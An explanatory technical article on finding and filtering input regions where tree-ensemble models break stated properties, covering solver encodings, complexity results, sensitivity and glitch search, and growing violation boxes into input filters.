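# Finding and filtering the input regions where learned models fail

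## What is a failure-inducing input region?

A failure-inducing input region is a part of a learned model's input space where the model breaks a stated requirement, or gives wrong answers much more often than elsewhere. The input space is the set of all inputs the model could receive. For a model that estimates house prices from seven numbers, every possible house is a point in a seven-dimensional space, and a region is a set of those points, such as all houses with a very large living room and no basement. Developers usually judge a model by its average accuracy, which can hide such a region almost completely. If the region holds one test example in a thousand, a model that fails on every input in it loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

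Someone who knows where the region lies can retrain the model, or leave it unchanged and add safeguards around it. An input filter decides whether an input may reach the model. An output check tests the input and the model's output against the requirement. A fallback handles the inputs that either check refuses, and may be other software, a person, a fixed answer or no answer. In *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges*, Sato, Kuruma and colleagues (2019) proposed input filters for business-critical models, reasoning that retraining can seldom remove every failure. Engineers can also set limits before they find any failure by stating an operational design domain, the conditions under which a component is supposed to work.

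### Breaking a property and giving a wrong answer

The word "failure" covers two different things here, and what anyone can establish about a region depends on which of them is at issue.

A property is a stated condition that the model's output must meet for every input in a given domain. Sato and colleagues wrote three of them for a model of house prices. If the size of the living room is 7,000 or more, the price must be at least 500,000; every price must be above 50,000; every price must be below 10,000,000. To find out whether the model breaks one of these at a particular input, one runs the model and compares the result with a number. Nobody needs to know what the house sold for. An input at which the model breaks the property is a violating input, or counterexample. (Some properties compare two inputs, for instance the fairness condition that two loan applicants who differ only in race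 get the same decision. A counterexample is then a pair.)

An estimate of 600,000 for a house that sold for 900,000 meets all three properties but is still badly wrong. Detecting the error requires the sale price. This recorded true answer is called the input's label, and labels exist only for inputs that somebody has observed.

This is why a property can be proved over a whole domain, while an error rate can only be estimated. A trained model is a fixed piece of arithmetic, and a property involves only the model's input and output. Whether any input violates the property is therefore a mathematical question, and for tree ensembles a program can in principle answer it. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) contrasts testing, which evaluates a finite sample of inputs, with formal verification, which ends in either a proof for all inputs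 or a concrete counterexample.

The price of a house, however, is a fact about the housing market and is not part of the model's arithmetic. The only way to check the model's predictions in a region is to collect labelled inputs from it and count the errors, and the conclusion weakens quickly as the number of labels falls. At the usual 95% confidence level, a model that is right on all 300 labelled inputs picked at random from the region could still have an error rate of about 1% there. If we test only 4 inputs and the model is right on all of them, its error rate could be as high as 53%.

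However, proving that a model satisfies a property doesn't show that the property is right. Some houses with enormous living rooms may well sell for less than 500,000, and a model that priced them correctly would violate the property. Kumar says explicitly that meeting his properties does not guarantee correctness, and that their thresholds are engineering bounds for one site rather than physical laws. An accurate model can also violate the properties. One that he trained on data from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake was right on 82.5% of test sites but violated all four.

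### Decision trees, ensembles and boxes

A decision tree produces a number through a sequence of tests, each comparing one input variable with a threshold (is income below 300?). The answer determines which branch comes next, and each path ends at a leaf, which holds the tree's output. A tree ensemble combines many trees. A random forest averages their outputs, while gradient-boosted trees, which the popular XGBoost program builds, add them. Tree ensembles are common for data in tables of numbers and categories, and *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) cites studies in which they outperformed neural networks on such data.

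Each test on a path from a tree's first test to a leaf narrows the range of a single variable, so the inputs that follow the path are exactly those whose variables all lie in certain intervals. A variable that the path never tests keeps its full range. A region with one interval per variable is called a box, which is a rectangle when there are two variables and the higher-dimensional equivalent when there are more.

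Suppose we choose one path from every tree in the ensemble. The inputs that follow all the chosen paths are those in the overlap of the paths' boxes. This overlap is either empty or another box, because two intervals overlap in an interval or not at all. Zhao and colleagues state in a lemma that these boxes cover the whole input space, that no two of them share an input, and that the ensemble's output is constant within each. The first two claims hold because an input follows exactly one path in each tree, so it belongs to exactly one combination of paths. The output is constant within a box because all its inputs end at the same leaves, so the sum or average of the leaves is the same for all of them. There are finitely many boxes because each tree has finitely many paths.

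A neural network generally has no comparable list of regions with one answer each, because its output changes continuously with the input.

### A worked example with two trees

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 10, and an ensemble that adds the outputs of two trees.

- Tree 1 gives 1 if x1 is below 4. Otherwise it gives 3 if x2 is below 6, and −1 if not.
- Tree 2 gives 2 if x2 is below 3. Otherwise it gives 0 if x1 is below 7, and 2 if not.

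The property requires the sum to be at least 1 whenever x1 is at least 4. Each tree has three paths, so there are nine combinations of paths. Each interval in the table includes its lower end and excludes its upper end, except that 10 is included.

| Tree 1 gives | Tree 2 gives | x1 | x2 | Sum | Share of area | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 | 3 | 12% | no demand here |
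| 1 | 0 | 0 to 4 | 3 to 10 | 1 | 28% | no demand here |
| 1 | 2 | below 4 and at least 7 | 3 to 10 | – | empty | – |
| 3 | 2 | 4 to 10 | 0 to 3 | 5 | 18% | met |
| 3 | 0 | 4 to 7 | 3 to 6 | 3 | 9% | met |
| 3 | 2 | 7 to 10 | 3 to 6 | 5 | 9% | met |
| −1 | 2 | 4 to 10 | below 3 and at least 6 | – | empty | – |
| −1 | 0 | 4 to 7 | 6 to 10 | −1 | 12% | **broken** |
| −1 | 2 | 7 to 10 | 6 to 10 | 1 | 12% | met |

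Two combinations are empty because their conditions on one variable contradict each other. Of the remaining seven, only the one with x1 from 4 to 7 and x2 from 6 to 10 breaks the property. Its sides are 3 and 4, so its area is 12 out of 100.

Neither tree alone determines this region. Tree 1 gives −1 wherever x1 is at least 4 and x2 is at least 6, an area twice as large as the region, but in the right-hand half of that area tree 2 adds 2 and the sum just reaches the required 1. An input filter that refused everything in tree 1's negative leaf would stop every violation, but half of the area it refused would be harmless. A filter on the exact region would refuse no harmless inputs. Sato and colleagues call a box like tree 1's negative leaf a violation range, meaning that it contains violating inputs and possibly harmless ones.

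The 12% is a share of area and doesn't measure how often the model will receive such inputs in use. If x1 and x2 tend to rise and fall together, high values of x2 may rarely occur with middling values of x1, and the region could go unnoticed for years. If someone tests the model on ten inputs drawn uniformly at random from the square, all ten will miss the region about 28% of the time (0.88 to the power of 10).

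Nine combinations are easy to check by hand, but real ensembles have far more. Sato and colleagues note that 100 trees with only two paths each already have 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. Their house-price model has 100 trees up to three tests deep, so each tree has up to eight paths and the model has up to about 10^90 combinations. Counting thresholds instead of paths shows that most of these must be empty. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes each region by where it falls among the sorted thresholds of each variable. The house-price model contains at most 700 thresholds. Spread evenly over seven variables, they cut each variable's range into 101 intervals and the whole space into 101^7 cells, or about 10^14. There can't be more non-empty boxes than that, but that is still too many to check one at a time.

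### Blocks, strips and points

Researchers who study the testing of ordinary, hand-written programs have names for the shapes of failing regions. Chen, Leung and Mak recount that Chan and colleagues observed that the performance of some testing strategies varied with how the failing inputs were distributed, and sorted the distributions into block, strip and point patterns. Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues (2019) give a small faulty program for each pattern in *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing*.

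In the block example, the program should return 2x when x and y are both between 0 and 10, but it returns x instead. It fails throughout that square and nowhere else. In the strip example, the programmer wrote "if y is at most 0" instead of "at most 1", so the program takes the wrong branch for every y above 0 and up to 1, whatever x is. In the point example, the program subtracts instead of adding, but only when x and y are both multiples of 4, so the failing inputs are isolated points spread evenly over the whole domain.

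Chen and colleagues collect several earlier studies that found failing inputs clustered together. Bishop found that the large majority of the faults in his study produced contiguous failing regions with sharp edges, and Ammann and Knight saw something similar in a small study of missile-control programs. Chan and colleagues thought blocks and strips were probably more common than points. All of this concerns hand-written programs, so it is suggestive at best for learned models.

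The three names are a bit misleading for anyone who wants to build a filter out of boxes, because they describe how compact a region is but not its orientation. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) counts a circular region as a block and a narrow ellipse as a strip. One box can exactly describe a rectangular block or a strip that runs parallel to an axis, but not a circle. The smallest square around a circle, which a filter needs if it has to stop every failure, has 27% more area than the circle. The largest square inside it leaves out 36% of the failing inputs. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) uses the inner square to illustrate how a tester might approximate a failing region from a few points on its edge.

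Diagonal strips are much harder to cover with boxes. If a strip with a vertical thickness of 0.01 runs from corner to corner of a square with sides of length 1, about 1% of the inputs fail, but a single box around the strip is the entire square. Ten boxes in a staircase still cover about 11% of the square, and reducing that to 2% takes around a hundred. Such shapes do occur. Of the six numerical programs into which Huang and colleagues inserted faults, one failed in a strip parallel to an axis, one in a strip at 45 degrees, one in a right-angled triangle and two in irregular regions. A few boxes are useless for a point pattern, because any box large enough to hold many of the failing points also holds the far more numerous good inputs between them.

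If a property refers to the inputs only through thresholds, as the one in the worked example does, the inputs where a tree ensemble violates it always form a set of boxes, possibly a very large number of them. The inputs where the ensemble gives a wrong answer need not form boxes, because the correct answer can change along a boundary that isn't parallel to the axes. For example, if the correct answer changes where x1 equals x2, the ensemble can only follow that diagonal in steps, and its wrong answers fall in small triangles between the steps and the line.

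### Why failures gather where data are sparse

Every leaf gets its value from the training examples that reached it, but a box of the whole ensemble may contain none. Suppose that no training example for the two-tree model had x1 between 4 and 7 together with x2 at 6 or above. Tree 1's value of −1 then comes entirely from examples with x1 at 7 or above, where tree 2 adds 2 and the total of 1 may fit very well. Tree 2's value of 0 comes from examples with x1 below 4 or x2 below 6. Both values are reasonable for the data behind them, but the output of −1 where the leaves overlap is only their sum, with no training example there to correct it.

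Even when a region contains a handful of training examples, training does little to make the model accurate there, because it reduces the total error over all examples and a handful contributes little to that total. A test set from the same source will have just as few examples in the region, and a tester who finds 4 out of 4 labels correct learns almost nothing. Kumar's earthquake model violated one property in a region with only 4 training observations.

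Measurements support this, though not very strongly. *A Hybrid Gaussian Process-Extreme Gradient Boosting Machine Learning Framework* (2026) predicts how far real spherical shells fall short of their theoretical buckling load. It sorts test samples into five groups by their distance from the nearest training samples. In the random forest, the two farthest groups contributed visibly to the large errors. A hybrid of boosted trees and a Gaussian process (a statistical model that fits a smooth surface) kept most samples in the sparsest regions close to zero error, with a few large misses. The two models had similar overall accuracy, explaining 91% and 93% of the variation in the test data, so sparse data hurt some models more than others. But this comparison is weak evidence because it relies on the shapes of two error histograms.

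*Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026) reports errors for a model that predicts the diversity of soil fungi from satellite data. The tenth of samples from the most thinly sampled places accounted for about 17% of the total error, 1.67 times its expected share. The tenth with the largest errors accounted for 39.7%. Thinly sampled places are a reasonable first place to look, but a search limited to them would miss more than half of the worst tenth's error, even if all the error in those places belonged to the worst tenth. Some failures don't come from missing examples at all. Two houses can have the same values for all seven inputs and sell for very different prices, and more sales records won't let the model tell them apart.

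## How can a solver show that a tree ensemble fails somewhere, or nowhere?

A tree ensemble only compares and adds numbers, so we can write it as a logical formula with arithmetic. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver either finds values for the variables that make such a formula true or proves that none exist. To search for failures, we give the solver a formula that is true exactly when an input breaks the property.

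### Writing the model as a formula

Sato and colleagues build the formula in four steps.

1. Each path through a tree becomes an implication. If every test on the path comes out as the path requires, the tree's output equals the value at the leaf.
2. A tree is all of its implications joined by "and". Every input follows exactly one path, so exactly one implication has a true condition, and that one fixes the tree's output.
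3. The ensemble is all of the trees joined by "and", plus an equation that sets the final output to their sum or average.
4. The query adds two things to the ensemble: the negation of the property and the limits of the domain.

Here is the query for the previous section's two-tree model, where y1 and y2 are the trees' outputs and y is their sum.

| Part | Formula |
|---|---|
| Tree 1 | (if x1 < 4 then y1 = 1) and (if x1 ≥ 4 and x2 < 6 then y1 = 3) and (if x1 ≥ 4 and x2 ≥ 6 then y1 = −1) |
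| Tree 2 | (if x2 < 3 then y2 = 2) and (if x2 ≥ 3 and x1 < 7 then y2 = 0) and (if x2 ≥ 3 and x1 ≥ 7 then y2 = 2) |
| Sum | y = y1 + y2 |
| Negated property | x1 ≥ 4 and y < 1 |
| Domain | 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 10 |

The property was that y must be at least 1 whenever x1 is at least 4. It fails only when x1 is at least 4 and y is less than 1, which gives the fourth row.

We can solve this formula by hand. Since x1 is at least 4, tree 1 gives either 3 or −1, and tree 2 gives 0 or 2. The only sum below 1 is −1 + 0, which needs x2 to be at least 6 and x1 to be below 7. Nothing contradicts that, so the formula is satisfiable, and a solver would return an example such as x1 = 5, x2 = 8, y = −1. A real solver guesses which comparisons are true and checks whether the guesses are arithmetically consistent. When it finds a contradiction, it records the combination of guesses that caused it and never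 tries that combination again. One contradiction can rule out a huge number of boxes, so a solver may succeed on ensembles with far too many boxes to list.

If we now restrict the domain to inputs where x2 is at most 5, tree 1 must give 3, y can't be below 3, and the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. Because the formula contains the property's negation, this proves that no input in the smaller domain violates the property. Sato and colleagues' method is fine, but they mistakenly write in one sentence that an unsatisfiable formula guarantees that no input satisfies the property.

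The solver can also run out of time or memory, which leaves open whether the ensemble fails anywhere. Any proof applies to the formula, not to the running software, which may round its sums differently.

Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, use a more compact encoding that represents each test as a choice instead of writing out each path. Either the test is true and the left branch's formula holds, or the test is false and the right branch's formula holds. They also shrink the problem before solving it. If the question concerns men aged 32 or older, no relevant input can take a branch for people under 23, so they delete that branch. If the solver still times out, they split the domain in two at the threshold that makes the most leaves unreachable and try each half separately. If the solver proves that one half contains no failure,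 that result holds even if it never finishes the other half.

### Why no method is fast on every ensemble

Such tricks help, but probably no method is always fast. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that deciding whether a tree ensemble ever gives a positive output is NP-complete. This means that a proposed input is easy to check by running the model on it, but a method that could quickly find such an input in every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

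Their proof starts from one of those problems, 3-SAT, where the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each of the variables makes every clause in a list true. A clause looks like "A or not B or C". They turn each of the n clauses into a tree at most three tests deep, which outputs 1 if the clause is true and −n if it is false. If all clauses are true, the outputs add up to n. If any clause is false, the total is at most −n + (n − 1) = −1. The ensemble therefore gives a positive output for some input exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

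This is a worst-case result, and people don't train models to encode logic puzzles. Kantchelian and colleagues suggest that the ensembles produced by standard training methods may be easy to check in practice. Much of the later work tests how far that is true.

### Looking for the worst violation or the nearest one

A yes-or-no query shows only whether the model fails, not how badly. Kantchelian and colleagues instead wrote the ensemble as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a quantity subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

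Each distinct test in the ensemble gets a variable that is 1 if the test is true and 0 if not. In the two-tree model, let a and b stand for x1 < 4 and x1 < 7, and c and d for x2 < 3 and x2 < 6. Each leaf also gets a variable, which is 1 if the input ends there. Call tree 1's leaves l1, l2 and l3 (with values 1, 3 and −1) and tree 2's leaves m1, m2 and m3 (with values 2, 0 and 2). The constraints are then:

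- a ≤ b and c ≤ d, because a number below 4 is also below 7, and one below 3 is also below 6;
- l1 + l2 + l3 = 1 and m1 + m2 + m3 = 1, because an input reaches one leaf per tree;
- l1 = a and l2 ≤ d ≤ 1 − l3, so that the active leaf of tree 1 agrees with its tests;
- m1 = c and m2 ≤ b ≤ 1 − m3, which does the same for tree 2;
- a = 0, because the property only concerns inputs with x1 at least 4.

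The solver minimises the model's output, l1 + 3·l2 − l3 + 2·m1 + 2·m3. The minimum is −1, with l3 and m2 active, and the constraints then force a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 0. This is the same box as before, with x1 from 4 to 7 and x2 from 6 up, but now we also know that the output is never lower than −1. A minimum of 1 or more would have proved that the property holds.

Kantchelian and colleagues mainly wanted to find the distance from a given input to the nearest one that the model classifies differently. Their program supports several distance measures. In the two-tree model, for example, the violation nearest to x1 = 8 and x2 = 5 lies just below x1 = 7 and at x2 = 6, so each variable changes by about 1, for a total of about 2. On a handwritten-digit task, they found that it took smaller changes to alter a tree ensemble's classification than that of any other kind of model they tried, even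 though the ensembles' accuracy was competitive. Checking only whether a violation exists within a fixed distance is a yes-or-no question again, which *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes is potentially much easier than finding the nearest violation.

### Settling for bounds

A solver can prove a property with less computation by showing that the output can't go beyond a certain value, without finding its exact maximum or minimum. The simplest bound adds up each tree's most extreme leaf value and ignores whether a single input can reach all of those leaves.

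Suppose we want to prove that the two-tree model never gives more than 2 when x2 is at least 6. In that domain, tree 1 gives at most 1 and tree 2 gives at most 2, so the simple bound is 3, which is too high to prove the property. But tree 1 gives 1 only when x1 is below 4, and tree 2 gives 2 only when x1 is at least 7. If we split the domain at x1 = 4, the bound is 1 + 0 = 1 where x1 is below 4 and −1 + 2 = 1 where it is at least 4, which proves the property.

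VoTE, a tool by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, uses a form of abstraction and refinement. It computes a range that contains every possible output for a large region, and splits the region only if that range doesn't show whether the ensemble can fail there. It handled ensembles of up to 25 trees with depths of up to 20 on data with few input variables, but there are many more ways to split a region when there are many variables.

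Hongge Chen and colleagues (2019) handled much larger models by turning the problem into one about graphs. Their graph has a dot for every leaf, and a line joins two dots from different trees if their boxes overlap. If every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share at least one point. So when a set of leaves, one per tree, are all connected to each other (a clique), some input reaches all of them. Finding the clique with the most extreme sum gives the exact answer, but this is again too slow for large ensembles. They therefore solve the problem exactly within small groups of trees, then add the groups' extremes as if one input could reach them all. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), the method gives a lower bound on how far an input must move before the model changes its answer, works for ensembles with thousands of trees, and can be stopped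 at any time. The model is safe around that input if the bound is large enough; otherwise, there may or may not be a violation.

Veritas, the tool that Devos, Meert and Davis introduced in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020), treats verification as a general optimisation problem. It builds up combinations of leaves one tree at a time, always extending the one that looks most promising given the best that the remaining trees could still add. The search produces an upper and a lower bound that move closer together as it runs. If it stops early, a gap remains, and the paper reports that this gap tends to be larger for ensembles with more trees or deeper trees.

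A common shortcut for models with more than two classes is to reduce the problem to one class against another. Devos, Cascioli and Davis show in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* that a naive version of this reduction can give incorrect results.

### Pairs of inputs

So far each question has concerned one input. In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) ask whether two inputs exist that differ only in certain chosen variables but that the model puts in different classes. If so, they call the model sensitive to those variables. They also require the model to be confident about both answers, because a pair on either side of a borderline decision isn't very interesting. In the example in their slides, *Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, two 25-year-old men apply for a loan. One spends 55,000 and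 the other 50,000, and the model confidently makes opposite decisions.

Encoding sensitivity to one variable takes two copies of the ensemble, with constraints that make all the other variables equal. This makes the problem harder, even when every tree has only one test. The lowest output of such an ensemble is easy to find, since we can choose the best value for each variable separately. But Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, prove that checking its sensitivity to one variable is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems).

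The subset-sum problem shows why checking a tree ensemble for sensitivity can be hard. The problem asks whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target. Take the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11. Three trees each add their number or 0, depending on a yes-or-no variable. A fourth adds −11.5 or −10.5, depending on the variable under test. Switching the variable under test from the first value to the second raises the total by 1, which turns it from negative to positive only if the chosen numbers add up to exactly 11. Since 3 and 8 do, the model is sensitive to that variable. With realistic numbers of variables, finding such a subset can be very hard.

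Ahmad and colleagues argue that ordinary SMT solvers are poorly suited to this because nearly all of the work is adding up the values of the active leaves. They used pseudo-Boolean constraints, in which every variable is true or false and the arithmetic uses whole numbers. They therefore had to round the leaf values, and they always rounded in the direction that makes a violation easier to find. If the solver finds no pair, none exists, but a pair it does find may fall slightly short of the required confidence. At their settings, for a model with 100 trees, a pair that should have 65% and 35% confidence might only have about 63% and 37%.

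Their tool, SensPB, took about 8 seconds on average for a model with 80 trees of depth 4, compared with 106 seconds for a plain SMT encoding. The other eight models were larger, with 50 to 200 trees of depth 6 or 8, and the plain encoding didn't finish within an hour on any of them. SensPB usually did, but its running time depended on much more than the number of trees. It took 16 seconds on average for a model with 200 trees of depth 6, trained on random data, but 20 minutes for one with 100 trees of depth 8, trained on particle-physics data, where the analysis of some variables hit the one-hour limit. Veritas found no solution within an hour on two of the larger models and ran out of memory on a third, although Ahmad and colleagues had to adapt it to a problem it doesn't solve directly.

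A year later, a mixed-integer programming method again performed best. Varshney and colleagues made two main improvements to the encoding of Kantchelian and colleagues. First, if a leaf's path never tests the variable in question, then either both inputs reach that leaf or neither does. They add this as an explicit constraint, which lets such leaves cancel out of the comparison. Second, they have the solver maximise the difference between the two outputs, which guides its search. They prove that the extra constraints remove no solutions, so a "no" is still a proof. Their tool, SViM, answered all 1,290 questions in their binary benchmark within an hour each, while SensPB timed out on 205 and the original encoding on 153. The encoding therefore seems to matter at least as much as the kind of solver.

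The paper's abstract mentions ensembles "with up to 800 trees of depth 8", but no model in the benchmark has both 800 trees and depth 8. The models with 800 trees have an average depth of 4 or 5, and the only ones with depth 8 have 60 trees.

### Glitches

Most of these methods need someone to state a property first. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) search for glitches, which are suspicious enough to investigate without a stated property. A glitch is a place where the output jumps one way and then back while a single input variable steadily increases. For instance, a model might reject applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65. They measure a glitch by dividing the smaller of the two jumps by the distance between the two outer inputs.

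The two-tree model contains a mild glitch. If x2 is 8 and x1 rises from 0 to 10, the output starts at 1, drops to −1 when x1 reaches 4, and returns to 1 at 7. Each jump is 2 and the jumps are about 3 apart, so the glitch's size, the jump divided by the distance, is about 0.67. If the second threshold were at 4.1 instead of 7, the size would be about 20. Chandra and colleagues prove that a glitch always involves thresholds on the same variable in two different trees, as it does here.

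Deciding whether a glitch of a given size exists is NP-complete, even if no tree is more than four tests deep. The tool Vikriti nevertheless found glitches in almost every model examined. In one that estimates whether a breast lump is malignant, the estimate fell sharply and then rose again as a measurement of cell shape changed slightly. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. Mixed-integer programming was again much faster than SMT. On one of the two diabetes models, it took less than a second per variable, compared with about 19 minutes for SMT. Finding the largest glitch was harder, and the search reached its 5,000-second limit on 5 of 15 models.

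Chandra and colleagues compared searching for glitches with searching for any small input change that flips the model's answer. For one model, an existing tool found 258 such flips around about 2,200 test inputs. In 35 cases the training labels also flipped nearby, so the model was probably right to change its answer. In 137 cases the nearby labels all agreed, which makes the flip suspicious, and in the other 86 there weren't enough data to tell. The same model had 34 glitches. An engineer who searches for glitches has far fewer results to check, but will miss many suspicious flips. Another model had 333 suspicious flips and no glitches. Some glitches will also be correct, because real quantities can rise and fall too. Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches come from a lack of training data in parts of the input space, which would fit the previous section's argument about sparse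 data, but they haven't tested this.

The following table collects the sizes. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the questions, time limits and data differ.

| Method or tool | What the user gets | Sizes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SMT | A violation or a proof | 80 trees of depth 4 within an hour, in tests by Ahmad and colleagues |
| Original mixed-integer encoding | The worst or nearest violation, or a proof | 4 to 800 trees, with 153 of 1,290 questions timing out, in tests by Varshney and colleagues |
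| Clique method | A guaranteed bound | Thousands of trees |
| VoTE | A violation or a proof | 25 trees, depths up to 20, few variables |
| Veritas | Two bounds that tighten over time | 80 trees of depth 4 for sensitive pairs, in tests by Ahmad and colleagues |
| SensPB | A sensitive pair or a proof | 200 trees of depth 6 |
| SViM | A sensitive pair or a proof | 800 trees of average depth 4 to 5; 60 trees of depth 8 |
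| Vikriti | A glitch or a proof | Up to 1,000 trees and depths up to 8, in most cases, according to Chandra and colleagues |

### Does the violating input ever occur?

A solver is constrained only by the formula it is given, so the violations it finds can be absurd. Varshney and colleagues trained models on the Adult census dataset and searched for sensitivity to age. The ordinary search returned a pair of records with ages 66 and 86. Both records described someone who had never worked but who also had a job in transport and worked 92 hours a week. An engineer could reasonably object that the model will never receive such an input and that there is nothing to fix.

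One remedy is to rule out impossible inputs. Devos, Meert and Davis do this by adding background knowledge to the query as further constraints. For example, if a dataset stores a category as several yes-or-no columns, exactly one of them must be "yes". Without this rule, a solver can combine branches that no real input could follow together, and find outputs far more extreme than any the model would produce on a real input. For the census data, one could add that people who have never worked have no working hours. This is the safest remedy because the constraints only exclude inputs that can't exist, but somebody has to think of all the rules.

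Varshney and colleagues get the information from the training data instead, in two ways. The first directs the solver towards violations that involve common inputs. For each variable, they calculate the share of training records that falls between neighbouring thresholds. Multiplying these shares gives a rough estimate of how common an input is, and the solver looks for the pair of inputs with the highest estimate. The second keeps the solver out of boxes that contain no training data. They use an SMT solver to find up to 1,500 such boxes, each restricting at most three variables.

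The average distance between the violations and the nearest data was 0.57 with neither method, 0.26 with the preference alone, 0.31 with the empty boxes alone, and 0.17 with both. The combination found a closer violation than the ordinary search about 87% of the time.

But the two methods differ when the solver finds no violation. A preference only affects which violation the solver returns, so finding none still rules out violations in the whole domain. If we forbid the empty boxes, finding none only rules out violations outside them. As we argued in the previous section, failures tend to gather where data are sparse, so forbidding these boxes excludes some of the most likely places for them. Inputs may also fall in these boxes once the model is in use, especially if someone has a reason to look for unusual inputs that fool it.

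Being close to the data also doesn't guarantee that an input makes sense. The improved search for sensitivity to age returned a pair only 0.019 from the data. Both members were women listed as husbands. Both had doctorates but scored only 13.5 on an education scale, while the nearest real record, a man with a bachelor's degree, scored 13. The first method treats variables as independent, so it doesn't account for how rarely "female" and "husband" occur together. However, Varshney and colleagues measure distance to the whole box in which the model's output is constant, so there may be ordinary people in the same box as these two.

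It therefore makes sense to run both kinds of search. An engineer who wants a guarantee needs to search the full domain, excluding only impossible inputs, while one who has found many violations and must decide which to deal with first should start near the data. Implausible violations also matter less if the remedy is an input filter, because blocking inputs that never arrive turns no one away. Neither search shows how much of the input space is affected, since one violating input could belong to a sliver of it or to a large part. Naik and colleagues make this criticism of the sensitivity tools, which stop at a single pair.

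## How is one failing input turned into a region that a filter can block?

When a solver finds that the two-tree model breaks its property at x1 = 5 and x2 = 8, it returns only that point. A filter that blocks only this input would still let through x1 = 5.001 and x2 = 8, where the output is also −1. Excluding violations one at a time and rerunning the solver would never finish, because with numeric inputs each violation has too many near-copies. Sato and colleagues at Hitachi instead grow a box around the first violation for as long as the solver keeps finding violations next to it. The filter then blocks every input in the box.

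### Growing a box

The method uses the solver, with the encoding described earlier, to check whether the model breaks the property anywhere in a given box. It has six steps.

1. Ask for a violating input anywhere in the domain. If the solver proves that none exists, stop.
2. Start with a box that contains only this input.
3. Choose a variable and check the strip just above the box. The strip is one step wide in the chosen variable and as wide as the box in all the others. If it contains a violation, add the whole strip to the box. Otherwise, leave the box alone and record the strip as empty.
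4. Check the strip just below the box in the same way, then move on to the next variable. Keep cycling through the variables until a full round adds nothing.
5. If the box has grown past any empty strips, cut it along their sides and discard the pieces that contain no violations.
6. Exclude the box from the domain and return to step 1.

Here is a run on the two-tree model from the point (5, 8), with steps of 1.

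| Round | Above in x1 | Below in x1 | Above in x2 | Below in x2 | Box after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 6, added | 4 to 5, added | 8 to 9, added | 7 to 8, added | x1 4 to 6, x2 7 to 9 |
| 2 | 6 to 7, added | 3 to 4, empty | 9 to 10, added | 6 to 7, added | x1 4 to 7, x2 6 to 10 |
| 3 | 7 to 8, empty | 3 to 4, empty | edge of the domain | 5 to 6, empty | unchanged |

The final box has an area of 12 and matches the violating region except for the edge at x1 = 7, which has no area. When the method excludes this box and searches again, the solver proves that no violations are left.

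The match is this good only because every edge of the region lies a whole number of steps from the starting point. With steps of 2, the strip below the starting point runs from x1 = 3 to x1 = 5. Half of it violates the property, so the box includes all of it. The box then covers x1 from 3 to 7 and x2 from 6 to 10, an area of 16, and a quarter of the area the filter blocks is harmless. Steps of 1 can have the same result. If the solver had returned x1 = 5.5 instead of 5, the box would have run from 3.5 to 7.5, also with an area of 16.

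The filter can avoid some of this waste by accepting any input with x1 below 4 before checking the box, because the property doesn't apply to those inputs. With steps of 2, this reduces the refused area back to 12. An engineer can always add the property's own condition to the filter in this way, with no extra solver work.

### Cutting out the empty parts

The violating region in that example happens to be a box. Suppose a stricter property requires an output of at least 2 for every input. The violations then form an L shape. One arm has x1 below 4 and x2 at least 3, and the other has x1 at least 4 and x2 at least 6. Together they cover an area of 52.

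If the method starts from (3, 4) with steps of 1, the first round produces a box with x1 from 2 to 4 and x2 from 3 to 5. In the second round, the solver finds no violations in the strip to the right, from x1 = 4 to 5, so the method records that strip as empty. The box keeps growing upwards. Once it reaches x2 = 6, the strip to the right is taller and contains violations, so the method adds it and continues extending the box to the right-hand edge of the domain. The final box has x1 from 0 to 10 and x2 from 3 to 10. Its area is 70, of which 18 is harmless.

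The method cuts the box along the four sides of the recorded strip, x1 = 4, x1 = 5, x2 = 3 and x2 = 5, extending each side into a line across the box. After each cut, it sets aside the piece that doesn't contain the starting point and uses the solver to check whether that piece contains any violations.

- The cut at x2 = 5 separates the upper part of the box, with an area of 50. It contains violations, so the method keeps it.
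- The cut at x1 = 5 separates the part of the remainder to the right, with an area of 10. It contains none, so the method discards it.
- The cut at x1 = 4 separates the recorded strip itself, with an area of 2. The method discards this too.
- The cut at x2 = 3 runs along the bottom of the box and changes nothing.

The upper part and a piece of area 8 around the starting point remain, for a total area of 58. The harmless area has fallen from 18 to 6. This last bit of harmless area remains because the record of the strip stopped at x2 = 5, while the violations to the right only begin at x2 = 6.

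The order of the cuts matters a lot. If we cut at x1 = 4 first, the piece to the right contains violations near its top, so the method keeps all of it and the total stays at 70. If we cut at x1 = 5, then x2 = 5, then x1 = 4, the total is 68. A strip in seven dimensions has 14 sides, and there are about 87 billion orders in which to cut along them. Sato and colleagues don't know of a way to predict the best order, so they try a few at random and keep the result with the smallest volume.

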